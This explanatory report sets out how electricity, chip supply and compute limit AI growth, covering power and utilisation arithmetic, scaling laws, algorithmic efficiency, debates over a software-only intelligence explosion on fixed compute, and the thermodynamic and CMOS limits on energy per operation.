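# Energy and compute as physical limits on AI, and the thresholds at which machines would no longer depend on human labour

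## The quantities: power, energy, chips and compute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on specialised chips. Data centres house thousands of these chips and draw electricity from the grid or from an on-site power plant. The supply of chips and electricity limits how much AI the world can run and how fast that amount can grow. The few quantities needed to measure these limits are easy to confuse. News reports mix up power and energy, and people use "compute" for both a speed and a total.

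Electricity from a power plant reaches the data centre through a substation. Some of it runs the cooling and the lights, and the rest goes to the computing equipment. Most of this equipment is servers, which are individual computers that each hold several AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The chips do arithmetic and give off heat. A company can use that arithmetic for training, which builds a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output), or for inference, which runs the finished model to do work such as answering a question or writing a page of code.

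### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt is one joule per second, so a 60-watt light bulb uses 60 joules every second, or 216,000 in an hour. Utilities measure energy in kilowatt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour is the energy used by drawing 1,000 watts for one hour. The average US home used 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, or 1,232 watts on average, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), a cost analysis for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. A single GB200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, draws nearly as much, at 1,200 watts.

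The power of whole sites is measured in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions of watts), and their energy use in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). A one-gigawatt site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year if it always ran at full power, but no site does. Announced gigawatts are a site's capacity, the most it can draw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. SemiAnalysis puts it above 80% for AI training and at 50–60% for ordinary cloud computing. Multiplying announced capacity by the hours in a year therefore overstates the energy used, often by a quarter or more.

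### From the site to the chip

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia rates its thermal design power at up to 700 watts. Strictly, this is the heat that the chip's cooling system has to handle, but *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, treats it as a proxy for the most power a chip can draw for a sustained period.

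An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, but the site needs roughly twice that per chip. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that the other parts of the server use about 575 watts per H100, and that storage, network switches and other machines outside the server add about 10%. These figures add up to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, before cooling the building.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power a whole data centre draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws, so at a PUE of 1 every watt would go to the computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for sizing data centres from satellite images and permits assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak load for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. Yearly averages are lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025.

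Estimates of total power per H100 therefore differ slightly. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 for other hardware and by 1.14 for the facility, which works out to 1.45 kilowatts. EPRI gives about 1.5 kilowatts, which matches the 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s at xAI's first Memphis data centre. Applying the same 1.14 to Patel and Nishball's count gives 1.6 kilowatts. A round figure of 1.4 kilowatts is therefore at the low end. For newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a site at peak load needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips.

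### Operations, speed and utilisation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of calculation in a training run, as joules measure an amount of energy. FLOP per second measures the speed of a data centre, as watts measure power. EPRI avoids the abbreviation "FLOPS" because it can mean either FLOP per second or the plural of FLOP.

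A chip's advertised speed can overstate how fast it can train a model, for two reasons. First, chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, so an H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Second, the speeds that Nvidia advertises usually assume "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Training rarely uses this shortcut, so Epoch AI halves the advertised values. For the H100, that leaves about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The largest number on the datasheet is 3,958 trillion, four times the theoretical maximum for 16-bit training without sparsity.

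The 8-bit figure also defines the H100-equivalent, a unit for adding up chips of different makes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million Google TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projected 1.4 million H100-equivalents for xAI's Colossus 2 site in 2026, compared with 100,000 for the leading data centres of mid-2024. The unit compares only peak speeds, and it is least reliable for inference, where memory and the links between chips matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

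Chips can't run at peak speed for long, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and because hardware keeps breaking. Patel and Nishball calculate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips whose optical links last five years on average, the first link would fail within about 26 minutes. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. EPRI puts it at 30–40% for most large training runs, and Patel and Nishball report up to 40% for 16-bit training and up to 35% for 8-bit.

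Better software can raise utilisation on the same chips. In a later benchmark on 128 H100s, Patel and Nishball found that 16-bit utilisation rose from 34% to 54% within a year. The tests used Nvidia's own cluster and scripts, so they probably show what a very good operator can reach. Meta reported 41% utilisation when training Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,000 H100s.

Low utilisation saves little electricity, because a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws well over 40% of its rated power. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers already average around 70% of their rated power, and expects higher utilisation to add little to power use. Raising utilisation would therefore mostly produce more computation from the same electricity.

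### From power to compute

These quantities combine into one formula:

> training compute = (site power ÷ power per chip, including overhead) × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

The bracket gives the number of chips the site can run. Multiplying that number by each chip's peak speed and by utilisation gives the site's actual speed, and multiplying by time gives the total compute. Here is the calculation for a one-gigawatt site full of H100s that spends 100 days on a single model.

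| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 1 gigawatt | assumption |
| Power per chip, with overhead | 1.4 kilowatts | Patel and Nishball |
| Chips | about 714,000 | arithmetic |
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Nvidia, halved for sparsity |
| Utilisation | 40% | Patel and Nishball |
| Time | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | assumption |
| **Training compute** | **about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP** | arithmetic |
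| **Energy at full power** | **2.4 terawatt-hours** | arithmetic |

Rounding the chip's speed up to 10¹⁵ gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is easier to remember and no less accurate, given the inputs. Patel and Nishball estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. EPRI estimates about 4 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025. The imaginary run would use more than 100 times as much compute as GPT-4's and about six times as much as Grok 3's. A site running at full capacity would use enough energy for the run to supply about 220,000 average US homes for a year. A site averaging 80% of capacity would use 1.9 terawatt-hours.

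The formula is good for estimating orders of magnitude and for comparisons that hold the assumptions fixed. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, the result drops to 2.1 × 10²⁷. Training with 8-bit numbers at 35% utilisation raises it to 4.3 × 10²⁷, so the number format affects the result more than the assumed overheads do. Newer chips, which do more operations per watt, would raise it further.

The formula can also be solved for utilisation. Patel and Nishball estimate that GPT-4's cluster had a peak speed of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and that the training run took 90 to 100 days. Together with their figure for total compute, this implies a utilisation of 40–44%, which is a little high but believable, so their estimates are at least consistent with one another. EPRI rearranges the formula to forecast electricity demand, calculating the power for a training run as its compute divided by its duration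 and by the efficiency of the hardware. A longer run spreads the same energy over more days, so it needs a smaller site.

### What the compute is for

A developer trains each model once, in a run that can last months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so companies want many of them in one place, although EPRI notes that developers have already synchronised training across data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. Inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and it consists of many separate requests, each of which operators can send to whichever site has spare capacity. A shortage of power at one location is therefore a bigger problem for training than for inference.

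Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments, the smaller runs in which researchers try out ideas for the next model. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power, and said it was unclear how the split would change. The categories have begun to overlap. Models that reason at length before answering learn partly from material they generate themselves, so part of their training is inference. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference to use about as much compute as its training.

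### Ceilings, speed limits and the constraint that binds

Suppose a company owns a one-gigawatt site and 500,000 H100s. Each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, so the site could power about 714,000. Chips are then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits how much compute the company can run, and another 200 megawatts would not add any. If the company buys 300,000 more chips, power becomes the binding constraint, because the site can run only 214,000 of them and the other 86,000 sit unused.

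So the claim that "power is the bottleneck" may be true one year and false the next, if somebody relieves the shortage. Companies can also partly substitute one input for another. By EPRI's figures, Nvidia's B200 does about 62% more calculation per watt than the H100, so a company short of power can do more computation at the same site by replacing its chips. A company short of chips can train for longer.

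Some limits restrict the level a quantity can reach. PUE cannot fall below 1, and utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who now achieves 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5. Other limits restrict how fast a quantity can grow. If turbine makers could equip ten gigawatts of new power plants a year (an invented number), they could eventually reach any total, but thirty gigawatts would take three years.

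Exponential growth can reach even a distant ceiling quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a doubling time of nine months for new AI computing capacity, counted by the chips sold each quarter, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that pace, one year of growth in chip sales matches the entire remaining gain from perfect utilisation, and raising a ceiling tenfold would delay reaching it by only two and a half years. A limit on the growth rate, by contrast, can bind today even if the ceiling is a thousand times current levels. EPRI calculates that power demand which doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, and calls this clearly unsustainable in the long term. Growth will therefore slow, but these figures don't show when, or which input will be short at the time.

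The first question is whether electricity, chips or something else will run short first as AI grows, and whether the shortage will stop that growth or only slow it. The second is what would end machines' dependence on human work. People now build the power plants, make the chips and lay the cables, and a technician may need hours or days to repair a failed server. Machines that took over such work would have to do it without using too much energy or money. To stop needing people altogether, they would also have to maintain and replace themselves.

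## How far AI capability depends on compute

Whether a shortage of chips or electricity also limits how capable AI can become depends on an argument with three premises:

1. With methods held fixed, a model becomes more capable only if its developer trains it with more compute.
2. Developers cannot get the same capability from something else, such as better methods or more computation at the time of use.
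3. Better methods take compute to discover, so progress in methods slows when compute growth slows.

There is strong evidence that more compute makes better models. But every year, better methods also greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The most important dispute is therefore whether methods could keep improving if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

### Scaling laws

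A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its "loss" measures how wrong its predictions are. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to training compute. In its simplest form:

> loss = L₀ + k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, and researchers fit k and a to the data. L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error is reducible. Suppose the reducible error is 0.40 and a is 0.15 (a round value for illustration). Ten times as much compute multiplies that error by 10^(−0.15), or 0.71, bringing it to 0.28. A hundred times as much brings it to 0.20, and halving it again takes another factor of a hundred. More compute always reduces the error, but each equal reduction takes many times more compute than the one before.

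Hoffmann and colleagues published the standard scaling law, known as Chinchilla, in 2022. It predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of training data, because a developer can use compute to increase either.

Researchers also compare compute with test results, because lower loss isn't the same as greater ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method for putting many different tests on one scale, which the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope that works out to about 15 index points for every tenfold increase in training compute. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, though better methods also contributed to that gain.

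Another measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems: the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share methods, so compute is nearly the only thing that varies. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. By this estimate, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The test covers only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

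GPT-5 seemed to break the pattern in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used less compute for its pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) than for that of GPT-4.5, a larger model that had disappointed many users. Continuing the old trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. More pretraining would probably still have helped, but OpenAI had better uses for the chips.

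### Training, inference and experiments

AI developers use only a small part of their compute for the final training runs of the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite You's estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90%. Studies of Chinese companies and of the open OLMo 3 models found similar ratios. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference for its users in 2025.

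So a company whose chip supply stopped growing could still train a much larger model by running fewer experiments. It could do this only once, and the gain could not be much more than tenfold. With fewer experiments, it would also learn less about how to build the next model.

Developers can also use more compute during inference, when a model answers, for example by letting it reason at length. This replaces some training compute, but inefficiently. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from earlier work imply that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would need roughly 10 to 90 times as much inference compute to do the same research work. The data go back to 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks, so the range is only a rough guide.

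In an analysis published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, gives the details.

Epoch AI's index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier material already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. This work depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of the older H200, a far larger advantage than in peak speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied about 73% of agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak computing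 speed.

The index describes what the hardware could do in theory. When Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. Growth will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in total capacity. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, brings about a 2.2-fold gain per chip. Demand may absorb all the added capacity. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

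### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods are the main substitute for compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. By one measure Cunningham and colleagues give, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Such large gains come from many small improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster, The Decoder reports.

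Estimates differ widely on how fast the compute needed to train a large model to a given capability is falling. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for pretraining fell by a factor of 3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put the factor at 2.5 for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. Other researchers also count post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason or use tools. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate a factor of 3.5 a year from time horizons, and Anson Ho (2026) estimates a factor of 10. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today.

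| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining, largest models | 2.5× | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Whitfill and colleagues | whole process | 3.5× | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ho, 2026 | whole process | 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are higher than earlier ones but, according to Ho and colleagues, broadly consistent with them. This consistency is weaker than it sounds because the ranges are so wide, with the 95% range around the 3.5-fold estimate running from about 1.9 to 37.

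The ranges are wide because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers calculate how much capability should have risen from extra compute alone and credit the remainder to better methods. Any error in the compute figures therefore distorts the estimate, and the compute used for models since 2024 is uncertain. Some of the remainder may also come from better data, and Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of it does.

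*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that gains from methods and hardware multiply. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplied by a threefold yearly gain from methods, this makes "effective compute" grow 15-fold a year. If training compute froze and methods kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still triple every year. Capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, so capability would grow at about 40% of its former speed. If the yearly gain from methods were tenfold instead of threefold, the figure would be nearly 60%.

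That calculation assumes that new methods work equally well at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that they don't: most of the gains so far have favoured large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute:

> capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the methods need larger training runs than anybody can run. On this account, a freeze in compute would eventually stop progress.

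Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reason to doubt that account. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. The historical record can't settle this, because compute grew throughout the period when researchers measured progress.

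### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker turned the link between compute and methods into a forecast. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that progress in methods depends on compute for experiments. Ideas may get harder to find as methods improve. In symbols:

> Y = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A the efficiency of the methods, C the compute for training and E the compute for experiments. The larger β is, the more each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and λ sets how much additional experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast. Training and experiments are each assumed to take a constant share of a company's research compute, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute and halves if compute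 growth halves.

The model leaves out both human and AI researchers, so it assumes that AI cannot speed up progress while the stock of chips is fixed. Adding human researchers changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues did so, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, published by The Information, in which growth slows from about 2028. After 2030, it assumes growth continues at the rate projected for 2029–2030. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in compute continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because a larger share of the progress towards them comes after compute growth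 slows.

These delays could be too short. If returns to compute diminish, as they may, given the levelling-off among larger models, a week-long horizon would come seven years late instead of two. The dates are based on the trend of 2019–2025, when time horizons doubled every seven months, and a faster trend would bring them all forward. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing growth "somewhat" and more investment in methods making up part of the loss. It also suggests that AI will do a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours.

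The slowdown had not begun by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, and that it has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But some of this growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, they would be using all of it within three or four years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, so a slowdown around the end of the decade is plausible even if the companies have enough money to buy more.

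### Could AI research continue on a fixed stock of chips?

If AI systems could do everything that human AI researchers do, the better methods they found would let the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which would then find still better methods. Some researchers think this loop could produce very rapid progress without any new chips, a scenario they call a software-only intelligence explosion. Others expect the systems to run short of compute for experiments, because testing each idea requires training a model.

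Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps output.

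The table shows how much research a laboratory could do if its compute stayed fixed and its labour multiplied. Output starts at 1, and both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers would only double the pace of research, whereas with an elasticity of 2, a thousand times as much labour would raise it 266-fold.

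*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure σ from companies' behaviour. Whitfill and Wu estimated wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

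They then replaced a company's total research compute with the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the leading models, because smaller experiments may not be informative and the leading models keep growing. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

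One estimate is well below 1 and the other well above it, so random error doesn't explain the gap. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. They might, if abundant labour went into designing experiments more carefully and choosing better ones. But ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, and then researchers have to test them using a lot of compute.

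The data are too weak to decide between these views. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. By You's estimate, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A different ratio would not affect the estimates if it had stayed constant, but if the ratio changed over the decade, either estimate could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

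If labour and compute are complements, progress can accelerate on fixed chips only if each improvement in methods makes the next so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers would set off an explosion. Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate from historical data that this doesn't hold. The requirement is much weaker if labour and compute are substitutes, and Whitfill and Wu think it might be met, though the evidence is mixed.

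OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) surveyed the company's researchers on what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. So they believe that AI labour can already replace a fair amount of compute. However, the survey records only opinions about a modest exchange of compute for AI labour, and the ceiling in the table appears only when labour becomes very abundant.

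AI labour also uses chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, each additional agent takes compute from experiments. Adding agents may also achieve little. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their gains mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors were still finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

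A shortage of human labour could also hold research back, even with unlimited compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the ceiling when AI can do only a share α of research tasks:

> maximum research capacity = human labour ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ measures how well one research task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks, research capacity can reach at most four times that of the human staff alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to 100 times. OpenAI's agents are still some way from doing 90% of tasks. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

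Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach and ask how strong the whole loop is now. Progress sustains its own acceleration, in their model, if

> return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability > 1

The calculation assumes a return to research of 1, because methods and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The effect of methods on capability is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The effect of capability on research must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

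For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this is a gain of about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion about the present.

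The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Using Ho's tenfold yearly gain instead of the threefold one roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The rapid growth in coding agents could raise the threshold, because if research inputs have grown faster than threefold, each unit of input has achieved less. A shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the loop further as AI labour became more abundant.

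Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measures how much progress each team makes. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

Even if research needs more compute, better AI can help pay for it, because more capable models earn more revenue to spend on more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than one that runs through software alone. The economic loop also depends on how quickly people can build chip factories and power plants, and on how much computation each unit of electricity can provide.

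## The energy needed per computation and its physical limit

The amount of AI that a given supply of electricity can run depends on how much energy each computation takes. A claim that AI is becoming more "efficient" can refer to the energy per operation or to the energy per task. Energy per operation is what a chip uses for one FLOP, and it depends on the hardware. Energy per task is what a piece of useful work takes, such as answering a question, so it depends on the software too. Neither is the same as total energy, which also depends on how many tasks people run:

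> energy per task = operations per task × energy per operation
>
> total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

Training adds to the total as well.

### Why energy per task falls faster than energy per operation

The International Energy Agency estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30–40% a year over the past decade, and that the gains are gradually slowing. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a similar rate, a doubling every two years. Performance per watt (FLOP per second per watt) is equivalent to FLOP per joule, so a 35% improvement means each operation takes 26% less energy.

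Energy per task has fallen much faster, by at least a factor of ten a year according to the IEA. Both rates can be right, because better software reduces the number of operations per task and the time that machines sit idle. If energy per task falls tenfold while chips become 35% more energy-efficient, software and better use of the machines account for the remaining factor of 7.4.

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Google researchers Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by the machines that run the Gemini assistant and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and building overhead 0.02.

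A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy. Better models reduced the energy by a factor of 23 and better utilisation by a factor of 1.4. Together these make a 32-fold reduction, so almost none of the improvement came from new chips. Google's engineers used models that activate only a small part of their network for each request, trained small models to imitate large ones, calculated with less precise numbers and processed many prompts together.

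The 33-fold fall probably overstates the general trend. It implies that the median prompt took about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above the 3 watt-hours that Alex de Vries estimated for GPT-3.5 in 2023, so Google may have started from an inefficient system. Google also ranks models by energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Moving most users to a smaller model would therefore cut the figure sharply, even if no model became more efficient.

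Prices are another rough guide to energy use, though they also cover chips and profit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of ten or more between April 2023 and March 2025. A tenfold fall over that period is only about threefold a year, so a tenfold yearly fall looks better supported for short text answers than for AI work in general.

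### Landauer's limit

Software can keep reducing the number of operations a task needs, but thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for each operation. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it discards information.

Landauer pictured a bit as a particle in one of two wells, the left for 0 and the right for 1. Suppose a computer has to reset the bit to 1. If the particle were known to be on the left, the computer could push it over the barrier and recover the energy on the way down. But a computer's circuits apply the same force whatever the data, so one push has to work from either well. Without friction, any motion could run backwards. The reversed push would then take a particle from a single starting state to two different end states, which is impossible under deterministic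 mechanics. A reset therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

Entropy gives the minimum amount. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A random bit has two possible states and a reset bit has one, so resetting it lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T this takes heat of

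> E = kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at 300 kelvin, or about 27°C. Squeezing a gas of one molecule into half its volume at constant temperature takes the same amount of work.

Some philosophers of physics consider Landauer's principle false, or think it adds nothing to the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, accepts that it is in a sense a restatement of the second law. He rejects the claim that a machine could discard information without dissipating the minimum energy the principle requires, because the proposed examples contain a hidden erasure, in which two branches of a program merge and the machine loses the record of which one it took. Whether the principle adds anything to the second law hardly matters to chip designers, since a restatement of that law limits them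 just as much.

An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit floating-point operations per joule at its peak speed, so each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). That is roughly 250 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. This ratio overstates how far the chip is from the physical limit, because each operation changes many bits, as *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also points out.

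The comparison is fairer if we count the transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, of which about 10% typically switch at a time. If each transistor that switches erases one bit, the minimum energy for the operation is 480 times Landauer's limit, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses about 500,000 times that per operation.

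### The nearer limit of present transistors

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), which represents a 1 or a 0 by the presence or absence of electric charge. To change a bit, the chip charges a transistor and its wires from the power supply, or drains the charge to ground. Almost all of the stored energy turns to heat. One cycle of charging and discharging costs

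> E = C × V²

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the wire or transistor holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues infer that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. At today's 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that much wire costs about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 8,000 times Landauer's limit. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design for a robot-control chip, also treats switching energy as a more realistic floor than Landauer's.

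Engineers can reduce the energy needed per computation with smaller transistors, shorter wires or lower voltage, but each has problems. The capacitance of a given length of wire has barely changed in fifteen years. Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, but a transistor at very low voltage no longer switches off properly. At the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, the "on" current is only about four times the "off" current. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved.

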